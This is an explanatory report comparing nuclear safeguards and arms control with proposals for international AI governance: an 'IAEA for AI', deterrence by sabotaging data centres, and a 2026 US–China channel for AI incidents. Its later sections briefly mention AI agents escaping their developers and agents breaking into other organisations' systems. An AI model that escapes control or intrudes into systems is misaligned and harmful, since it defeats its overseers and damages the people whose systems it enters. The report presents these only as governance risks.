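Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. Inspectors regularly visited its main research centre, at Tuwaitha, and found the declared material in order. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider access, and they uncovered a secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that routine inspections did not cover, and some at plants on sites Iraq had never declared. One of the programme's main enrichment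 methods, which separates isotopes with large magnets, dated from the American wartime bomb project, and outside experts had not expected anyone to revive it.

In 1993 the IAEA began a review called Programme 93+2. It found that the agency could adopt some new methods under its existing legal authority, such as wiping surfaces at places inspectors already visited and testing the samples for traces of undeclared work. Other methods needed each state's consent, so in 1997 the agency's Board of Governors approved a model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts the protocol declares much more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of specialised equipment, and lets inspectors into places where it has declared no nuclear material.

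The IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful use if the country has both a full safeguards agreement and the protocol, and inspectors find no sign of diversion or hidden activity. It first did so in 1999. According to a statement to the Board by the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, 75 states now have this conclusion and the agency is still evaluating another 63. The protocol is voluntary, and in 2024 the IAEA could vouch only for the declared material in 31 states without it.

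The model text for the reform came six years after Iraq's programme was discovered, and most countries signed up later still. In the meantime, a war had ended the programme. If an AI inspectorate took six years to fix a comparable gap, developers would have moved on by several generations of models.

The IAEA does its work on a modest budget. It reports that in 2024 its staff carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations while applying safeguards for 190 states. Its regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025). Nuclear verification receives €171.4 million (39% of the operating budget), or about €0.9 million per state under safeguards.

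The IAEA's 180 member states kept its regular budget at the 2025 level in cash terms and rejected an increase to match inflation. This gave the agency 3.8% a year less than originally proposed, while it has more and more material to check. In the EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5*, on the draft budget for 2027, the European Union accepted that safeguards would probably need more money.

Countries still argue about technical help, the older half of the bargain. In July 2026, Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna complained that safeguards take most of the IAEA's regular budget and leave technical cooperation dependent on extra contributions. The budget gives safeguards 39%, and Iran has its own reasons to want a less active inspectorate. But most of the money for cooperation projects does come from outside the regular budget, so countries that accepted inspection in return for help have some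 reason to ask how secure that help is. The IAEA expected to have €129.1 million for these projects in 2026.

### Three versions of an "IAEA for AI"

The best-known proposal is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by three of the company's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They expected the world would eventually need an international authority over every project above a certain level of capability, or of resources such as compute. The authority could inspect AI systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, limit how widely a model was deployed, and set how securely its developer had to protect it. Companies would adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, individual countries would follow, and the international authority would come later. Smaller projects would need no licences or audits, and each country would decide what AI may say.

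This version includes inspectors like the IAEA's. Its suggestion that the authority track compute and electricity also resembles the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material, although counting chips is different from counting nuclear material. In other respects, the proposal goes well beyond the IAEA, which can't stop a country from running a power station or decide how heavily the station must be guarded. When the IAEA finds a breach, it reports to the Security Council, where the veto that Baruch opposed still applies.

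A threshold for AI would also need frequent revision. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute, so a limit that was safe when governments agreed on it could be too high a few years later. The IAEA has not had this problem, because its significant quantities and conversion times depend on physics and metalworking. The figures in its glossary were the same in 2022 as in 2001.

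The three founders offered countries no equivalent of the nuclear fuel and training that gave those without the bomb a reason to accept inspectors. Perhaps they saw no need, since the projects their agency would inspect belonged to the leaders in AI. A company or government at the frontier already has chips, models and researchers, but it lacks assurance about its rivals. For the United States and China, the inducement would therefore have to be inspection of the other side, as in Gan's joint pause. The IAEA's record is of little help here, because the strongest nuclear states have only ever accepted inspection voluntarily.

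Countries behind the frontier would need a different incentive to stay below the threshold. The closest equivalent to reactor fuel might be access to a finished model over the internet. Low-enriched uranium can run a power station but can't go straight into a bomb. Similarly, a country that uses a model on someone else's computers doesn't get the model file or the means to train a stronger one. However, the supplier could cut off access, and a government might not want its hospitals and ministries to depend on such a service. Giving the country chips or model files would solve this problem but would repeat what happened with India's reactor.

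Altman returned to the idea at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. AFP's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026) reports that he said the world "urgently" needed to regulate AI and could set up an organisation similar to the IAEA to coordinate the effort. He worded the proposal cautiously, saying "we expect the world may need something like an IAEA", according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). He stressed that such a body should be able to respond rapidly to changing circumstances. A year earlier, he had warned that tight rules could hold the United States back in the AI race, according to Daily Sabah's *AI regulation 'urgently' needed, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026).

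The nearest nuclear precedent for coordination and rapid response is the IAEA's role in accidents, which is separate from the kind of audits and inspections proposed in 2023. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, governments agreed to give early warning of radiation that might cross borders, with the IAEA passing on the information. Altman also argued in Delhi for spreading AI widely, saying that centralising it in one company or country "could lead to ruin". Wider access could serve as an inducement, like nuclear fuel, if countries received it in exchange for accepting an AI agency's rules.

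By July he was proposing something looser still. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, describe a Financial Times article in which he called for a "simple framework" built around an American-led forum of governments and independent technical experts. They consider this better than leaving every country to improvise, but point out that he did not mention the United Nations.

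Simon Chesterman, of the National University of Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, had both worked on the UN's advisory body on AI. They want an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would maintain a shared base of evidence and support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents. It would also help governments build their regulatory capacity and give them a trusted place to exchange information about risks from the most advanced systems. Under their proposal, the agency would not license every model. It could build on the existing international network of government AI institutes, which already works on shared measurement methods.

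This version would take on the IAEA's functions apart from safeguards, namely technical standards, expert help and the exchange of information. Of the three versions, it comes closest to matching the IAEA's offer of know-how, since a country without the staff to assess a powerful model would get help in doing so. It has no real counterpart to the offer of nuclear fuel. Chesterman and Hall worry that poorer countries lack compute and data, but do not suggest that the agency should hold a stock of chips for them. The agency may not need to offer its members much, however, because it would require so little of them.

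They also see AI mainly as a contest between public authority and private companies, and only secondarily as one between China and the West. Their agency's task therefore also differs from the IAEA's. Governments own or license nuclear plants and answer for them under the treaty, but most have no authority over the companies whose models their citizens use.

### Can an agency come before an agreement?

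The history of the IAEA supports an objection to all of these proposals. The United States and the Soviet Union both helped negotiate its Statute, and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. Soviet leaders particularly feared a West German one. The two governments worked out the core of the NPT together in the 1960s, and the IAEA gained the right to inspect all the nuclear material in countries that joined the treaty only after that. The agency put into practice an agreement that the powers had already reached. If the United States and China can't agree to limit AI, a new agency would have no limit to enforce, and founding it would not create one.

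Chesterman and Hall reply that waiting for unanimity would mean paralysis. They would start with a coalition of willing states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and responsible companies, and let it gain legitimacy over time. The states they name include Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore and the Gulf states. They write that the United States and China would be indispensable in the long run, but that the coalition should not wait for them to start.

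The IAEA existed for nearly 13 years before the NPT took effect, so the treaty's drafters could assign verification to an agency that already had inspectors and procedures. The treaty began without two of the five nuclear powers, France and China, which did not join until 1992, but it included both superpowers from the start. Eisenhower had been willing to begin without full inspection, but only if the Soviet Union took part.

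The reply is persuasive for evidence, testing standards and training, where a coalition can do useful work whoever else takes part. It is much weaker for OpenAI's original purpose of controlling the largest projects, because most of those are in the United States and China, and neither government would be bound. The coalition could still develop tests and train inspectors before any country agreed to admit them. If the two governments later wanted a limit, inspectors would be ready to check it, which might save some of the years the IAEA needed after Iraq.

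## Iran and North Korea: what follows when a state breaks the rules

The IAEA can report a breach but can't punish it. Its 35-member Board of Governors decides whether a country has broken its safeguards agreement and refers serious cases to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto either. Enforcement therefore depends on what a few powerful governments want at the time. In both Iran and North Korea, outsiders learned of violations long before they found an effective response, if they found one at all.

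### Iran's hidden plants and the 2015 deal

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz that it had not declared to the IAEA. The rules of the time arguably allowed this, because a state normally had to describe a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. But the next year inspectors found that Iran had also imported uranium and experimented with enrichment without reporting either.

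The Board took until February 2006 to report Iran to the Security Council. The Council told Iran to stop enriching uranium. Iran refused, so the Council imposed sanctions that December and tightened them several times up to 2010. Russia and China could have vetoed the sanctions but voted for them. But the first sanctions came more than four years after the exposure, and Iran kept installing centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. American and European measures against Iran's oil exports and banks from 2012 probably hurt it more than the Council's sanctions did.

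In 2015 Iran reached an agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and Germany. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, enough for power stations, and to keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process. That much gas contains about 203 kg of uranium, of which little more than 7 kg is uranium-235, so even a perfect enrichment plant could not have extracted the 25 kg that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity. Iran also removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and applied the Additional Protocol. The negotiators wanted the breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb, to be about a year, so that other governments could respond before it succeeded. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025),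 verifying the agreement cost about €10.4 million a year, more than eleven times what the agency spends on safeguards in an average country.

The deal also included a way around the veto. If any party complained to the Council of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution. Baruch had wanted to remove the veto over punishment, but this "snapback" kept the veto and let a permanent member use it to bring sanctions back.

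The snapback could penalise only Iran, however. Inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within the limits when President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions, but the other parties had no comparable way to penalise the United States. Iran kept to the limits for another year and then began to exceed them. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and two months later it started enriching uranium to 60%.

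### The strikes and the missing stockpile

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, because Iran had not cooperated over nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. Inspectors stopped work when the attacks started, and by the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw them all, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

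The same report gives the last figures for Iran's most sensitive material. The agency estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, and inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. If all the verified material was at 60%, the calculation is:

432.9 kg × 0.60 = 259.7 kg of uranium-235

259.7 kg ÷ 25 kg per significant quantity = 10.4

By the IAEA's measure, that is enough for about ten weapons (10.6 in the full estimate). Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, has also warned of as many as ten bombs, according to The Pioneer's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s been unable to inspect Iranian facilities*. Iran would still have to enrich the material further, turn it into metal and build the rest of each weapon, but little enrichment remains. A plant that starts with natural uranium has done well over 95% of the work needed for weapons-grade material by the time it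 reaches 60%.

The IAEA is supposed to check such material every month. By November 2025 the check was "long overdue", according to Reuters' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025), and a year later inspectors still had not seen the stockpile. Grossi wrote on 13 November 2026 that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material, as The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports. In early 2026 the IAEA saw vehicles in satellite images moving regularly around the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored the uranium, but the images can't show what is inside.

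Inspectors had also planned to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

Attempts to restore inspections have failed. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo. Later that month the snapback triggered by Britain, France and Germany restored six old Security Council resolutions. Russia, China and Iran rejected the move as invalid, and in November Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, two days after indirect talks between Washington and Tehran in Geneva. In June a draft memorandum between the two governments required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium in return for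 a waiver of sanctions, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). But the United States resumed large-scale strikes on 8 July, accusing Iran of breaking the terms on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, according to *US waiting for Iran’s next move on ending war* from the Russian state agency TASS.

On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The IAEA's Statute had required this since the finding of June 2025, but Britain, France, Germany and the United States said the Board had waited to give Iran more chances to comply, in a statement published by the UK government as *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). Russia and China voted against the referral, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judges Council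 action unlikely because both can veto it. In November, Russia and China joined Iran in saying that inspections could fully resume only once attacks and threats had ended, according to *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of 'Unprovoked Aggression'* by Al-Manar, the television channel of Hezbollah, Iran's Lebanese ally.

As of 4 December, the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports, and Trump had said it would "make sense" for Israel to strike again once it had a new government (CBS News, *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*).

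The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew about, which sanctions had not done. It also ended the near-daily inspections that would have shown whether Iran was rebuilding. Iran may now want a bomb more than it did before. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that Iranian members of parliament debated in November whether to leave the NPT.

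### North Korea's exit

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1992, IAEA inspectors took samples at its Yongbyon site and concluded that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. The government refused to let them see two suspected waste sites and threatened to leave the treaty. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006.

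Inspectors had given 14 years' warning before North Korea's first nuclear test. The Security Council imposed sanctions within a week of the test, but North Korea already had the bomb. Even before then, military action would have been very risky because North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. The sanctions have since weakened. Russia and China vetoed new ones in 2022, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the existing ones.

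The NPT allows a state to leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. A state can therefore build nuclear expertise and facilities as a member in good standing and withdraw when it wants a weapon. An AI treaty with the same clause would let a member accumulate chips and researchers legally before it left.

### What inspectors can't settle

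Chemical weapons inspectors have had similar trouble. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) compares the IAEA's record in Iran with that of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in Syria and Russia. An OPCW member that suspects another can request a "challenge inspection" at 12 hours' notice, but no member had ever done so when Wasil wrote.

The OPCW suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 for violating the ban on chemical weapons, but Russia protected its ally from stronger measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. Russia had lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council and faced American sanctions, yet the OPCW opened no official investigation into the alleged use. A treaty on AGI would be even harder to enforce, because the United States and China, the two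 states that most need watching, each have a veto in the Security Council.

Wasil still thinks such agreements are worth having. Inspectors give governments facts they can trust, and an agreement on AI would only have to hold long enough for researchers to learn how to build advanced systems safely. He writes that nobody knows how long that research would take, and that politics might allow a joint laboratory 10, 30 or 50 years for it. The Iran deal is a discouraging precedent for even the shortest of these, because the United States left less than two and a half years after the deal took effect. Wasil noted in November 2024 that other countries supported the deal and that negotiations had continued, but the snapback ended it within a year.

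In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, a post written while Iran was being bombed, Miles Brundage supports an AI agency but argues that it could not resolve such a crisis. Iran was attacked even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings. Brundage adds that the crisis might have been avoided if the 2015 deal had survived. An agency can establish whether a country is following the rules, but other governments have to decide how to respond if it isn't.

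He also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors can measure large-scale enrichment, but they can't easily tell whether a government has decided to build a bomb. Israel and the United States apparently disagreed about whether Iran had. An AI inspectorate could probably keep track of the ten largest data centres, which cost billions of dollars each. It would have much more trouble tracking the thousandth largest, or discovering that a company had switched off a safety feature because it slowed automated research.

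Brundage thinks breakout could take hours, minutes or even seconds for some dangerous changes to an AI system, though he stresses that nobody knows. He hopes AI auditors trusted by all sides could help inspectors keep up. These auditors might speed up detection, but enforcement has been slow. The IAEA Board took 15 months to refer Iran to the UN Security Council, and even the snapback of UN sanctions takes 30 days, so penalties for such a fast breakout would have to take effect without a meeting.

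Inspection can also make a country feel less secure. The Business Times notes that military action against Iran has twice followed IAEA findings, and Iran accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. The timing doesn't show that the findings caused the attacks. But a government that has to declare its largest data centres to an AI agency could reasonably worry that it was giving its rivals a list of targets.

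### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the vulnerability of data centres to keep the peace. They call this form of deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

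Their argument starts with a state that is close to building superintelligence alone. If the state succeeds and keeps control of the system, it could dominate every other country. If it loses control, the system could endanger everyone. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project, and sabotage is relatively easy. They could begin with covert cyberattacks that degrade training runs and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. A government that expects this response should not try to build superintelligence alone.

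*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that the leading AI powers are already in this situation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also says that a standoff based on threats of sabotage may be the default, and it adds poisoning a rival's models and attacking chip supply chains to the list of possible methods. Sabotage does not require a treaty, and no member of the Security Council can veto it.

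The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Both kinds of deterrence rely on fear of the response, but they differ in what a state has to notice and when it has to act.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| **What it deters** | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance through AI |
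| **Warning** | Missile launches and explosions | Intelligence about a rival's research |
| **Response** | Retaliation after an attack | Sabotage before the project succeeds |
| **Cost to the offender** | National destruction | Loss or delay of an AI project |

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that such a standoff could become unstable. They recommend that states tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let outsiders see some of what the data centres are used for, which would amount to a limited form of inspection.

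### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford objects that MAIM lacks the clear red line of nuclear deterrence. A government knows when a nuclear weapon has hit it, but if an AI company automates a little more of its research every month, its rivals may never see an obvious time to act. The main concern in *Superintelligence Strategy* is AI systems taking over AI research, and states could try to draw a line there. They would still have to agree on how much automation was too much, and a state that struck too early would be attacking an ordinary commercial project.

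A related difficulty is that rivals may not be able to see dangerous progress. MAIM assumes that they can monitor and interrupt it, and that interrupting it will prevent superintelligence, according to *Refining MAIM*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches the risks of advanced AI. Satellites can find a very large data centre, but an important new algorithm might look like routine work from outside. Spies inside the company would help, but a government could not be sure it had enough.

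Sabotage is less likely to succeed when compute is dispersed. A hidden site with 1,000 chips is not much of a threat, because a very large training run there would take years. A hundred such sites working together would be a threat if the connections between them were fast enough, and a saboteur would have to find and disable many of them. Bombing the sites also would not destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere.

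Gan's example of an AI pause shows how these doubts combine. In it, inspectors needed about a 32% chance of catching a cheater to deter cheating. If successful sabotage would leave the cheater as badly off as a resumed race, a rival needs the same chance of both noticing the project in time and stopping it. A rival might have a 60% chance of noticing in time and a 50% chance of then succeeding. Neither figure looks especially low, but together they give only a 30% chance of stopping the project, so cheating would still be slightly worthwhile.

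Attacking a data centre also risks escalation. The country that loses it might retaliate, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Iran's history offers some evidence, though Iran was much weaker than the states attacking it. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz around 2010, and Iran replaced them. In April 2021 an explosion damaged the same site. Iran blamed Israel and escalated within days, announcing that it would enrich uranium to 60%. Repeated sabotage delayed the programme but did not deter Iran from continuing it.

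Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into a permanent advantage. They argue that states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and should therefore make those threats as stable as possible. This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that governments would otherwise leave each other's projects alone, but it depends on governments believing that superintelligence is close and would be decisive. A government that doesn't believe in the danger is unlikely to risk a war to prevent it. Not everyone accepts that superintelligence is close or would be decisive, and Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites MAIM, the strategy Hendrycks and Khoja defend, as an example of the hype about AI's effects on deterrence.

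The reply is also weaker on the danger of mistakes. A training run could fail because of sabotage or an ordinary software fault, and a government that guessed wrong might retaliate against a country that had done nothing. To avoid that, the two sides would need a way to talk quickly, before either had established the cause.

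## From the 1963 hotline to the 2026 US–China channel for AI incidents

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American and Soviet leaders bargained over a possible nuclear war by telegram. The Soviet ambassador in Washington handed his coded cables to a bicycle messenger. One long letter from Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, took about 12 hours to reach President Kennedy, and when Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles, he had Moscow radio broadcast the answer to save time. Over the next three decades, the two governments first set up a faster telegraph line and eventually placed inspectors at each other's missile factories. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up their own line for AI incidents, but they have not agreed to limit AI development.

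### The hotline and the test ban

The hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in June 1963 was a pair of teleprinters, not the red telephone people often imagine. Written messages allowed time for translation and thought. Each government promised to keep its end running and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government, so it was clear who would answer. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship, and Soviet forces nearby could check his message against what they saw.

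The hotline didn't limit any weapon, but the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963, banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. Talks on a complete ban had begun in 1958 and stalled over underground tests, because instruments could not always tell a small explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union offered two or three. In July, the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty and finished in under two weeks.

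Fear helped bring about the 1963 test ban. The Cuban missile crisis was only nine months old, and radioactive fallout was turning up in milk. Fallout also made the ban easy to check, since other countries could collect the debris that drifted across their borders. But the treaty did little to slow the arms race. Both superpowers carried out more tests after it than before, nearly all of them underground. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards.

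### Counting launchers from space

Limits on the weapons themselves took another nine years. In 1962 the United States had seven or eight times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, so a freeze would have made Soviet inferiority permanent. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States, and neither government expected to win by building more.

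The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in May 1972. A treaty restricted defences against missiles, and a five-year interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers. The United States had 1,054 on land and the Soviet Union about 1,600. The American lead in bombers and in missiles carrying several warheads offset the Soviet lead in land-based launchers.

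The negotiators counted launchers because satellites could detect them. A missile silo takes months to dig and can't be moved. Each side used its own satellites and sensors, known as "national technical means", so neither had to accept inspectors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and sensors or deliberately hide launchers from them. The limits of this arrangement became clear in 1983, when American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that broke the treaty on missile defences. The Soviet government took six years to admit the violation.

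Satellites also couldn't show how many warheads each missile carried. The United States put three on each of its 550 Minuteman III missiles, so 550 permitted launchers could send 1,650 warheads to separate targets. Both sides' warhead counts rose steeply while the number of launchers was frozen. A limit on AI chips would have a similar weakness, because better algorithms let the same chips do more.

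### Inspectors at the factory gate

Each side needed people in the other's territory to count warheads, or missiles that could move through a forest. The Soviet Union resisted this until Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. Two years later, he and President Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

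A complete ban made violations easy to recognise, as the uranium monopoly proposed in 1946 would have. The two governments exchanged lists of their missiles and sites. Inspectors checked the lists, watched the missiles being destroyed and could return at short notice. American inspectors also spent years at the gate of a Soviet factory in Votkinsk, because it made a permitted missile whose first stage closely resembled that of a banned one.

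The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 applied these methods to long-range weapons. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Its successor, New START, took effect in 2011. The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026) lists each country's limits as 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers, whether deployed or not.

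Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged data twice a year and gave each missile and bomber its own identification number. Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year. On some visits the inspectors chose a missile and their hosts opened its nose, keeping the warheads covered so that the inspectors could count them without learning how they were built.

A few random checks can go a long way. If a country has put too many warheads on a share *f* of its missiles, and inspectors check *n* missiles at random, their chance of finding at least one violation is roughly:

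1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If one missile in ten is overloaded, four checks give inspectors a 34% chance of finding one, and ten checks give them a 65% chance. In Gan's example of an AI pause, a 32% chance is enough to deter cheating. The method depends on a reliable list to choose from, and it suits missiles because they are large, expensive and few.

### What survived New START

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the treaty's limits. Russia also stopped sending the required data, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

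Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump let the treaty lapse, calling it badly negotiated, and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said arms control was no longer possible without China. Russian officials reply that a wider treaty should also cover Britain and France.

It is unclear whether anything informal replaced the treaty. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast recorded that week, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By October, according to Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!*, the two countries had no tacit understanding and were not negotiating a new agreement. Fox News cites expert estimates of about 1,700 deployed warheads on each side. That is above the old limit but isn't evidence that either side broke it, because the treaty counted each bomber as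 one warhead however many it could carry.

Kommersant points out that several Cold War agreements on reducing the risk of war remain in force, including one from September 1971. Under it, each government must tell the other at once about any accidental or unexplained incident that could detonate a nuclear weapon. It must also report unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems if they could create a risk of nuclear war, and give notice of missile tests that will cross its own borders toward the other country.

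| | What it limited | How the parties checked | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hotline (1963)** | Nothing | No checks needed | In force |
| **Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)** | Tests above ground, in space and under water | Fallout and remote sensors | In force |
| **Accidents agreement (1971)** | Nothing, but it requires warnings | Each side relies on the other's report | In force |
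| **SALT I (1972)** | Launchers and missile defences | Satellites | Launcher freeze expired in 1977; US left the defence treaty in 2002 |
| **INF Treaty (1987)** | All land-based missiles of intermediate range | Data exchange and inspectors | US left in 2019 |
| **START (1991)** | Warheads, missiles and bombers | Data exchange and inspectors | Expired in 2009 |
| **New START (2010)** | Warheads, missiles, bombers and launchers | Data exchange and inspectors | Expired in February 2026 |

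The agreements on communication have outlasted all the ceilings on nuclear arms. Keeping these agreements takes little effort and does not require either government to give up a weapon.

China has never accepted a cap on its nuclear arsenal. It has about 600 warheads, compared with roughly 4,000 each for the United States and Russia, and has long insisted that both countries make deep cuts before it negotiates. The last American–Chinese meeting on nuclear arms control took place in November 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China declined to continue the talks because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.

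On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on nuclear risks. They gave no timetable, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they did not mention negotiating reductions. Xi's statement left out China's usual condition about deep cuts, which may be a small opening for negotiation. Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if they halted their build-up. He called such a cut "a hard thing".

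### What the United States and China have agreed on AI

American and Chinese officials held one formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They set out no way to verify this. It's hard to see how they could have, because an inspection thorough enough to confirm human control would reveal some of the most sensitive secrets of a country's nuclear command system. Neither government gave up much by agreeing, since neither is likely to want AI to make that decision.

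Trump and Xi went further in Washington in September 2026, agreeing to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry described the same two steps but called the technology AI, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

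Some commentators compared the new channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would staff each end of the channel.

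Both questions are harder than they were in 1963. The American and Soviet governments owned their nuclear weapons, and their armed forces would normally learn of an accident first. If an AI agent escapes from an American company, the company will probably find out before the president does, so a warning to Beijing depends on how quickly the company reports to Washington. Requiring companies to report escapes would therefore matter as much as the channel.

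The receiving government also has to believe the message. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same Straits Times article, imagines AI agents breaking into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, much as OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems earlier in the year. He writes that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that the break-in was not a deliberate attack. In 1967 Soviet forces could watch where the American aircraft went, but an intrusion by a runaway agent might look exactly like one by a spy agency. The spy agency would also have every reason to blame a runaway agent for its own intrusion.

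Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had led the preparatory talks. On 10 November he said the United States wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against illusions, because American and Chinese interests would not always coincide. Such exchanges could make a later agreement easier to negotiate, but they don't require either government to stop anything.

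### Two accounts of Shenzhen

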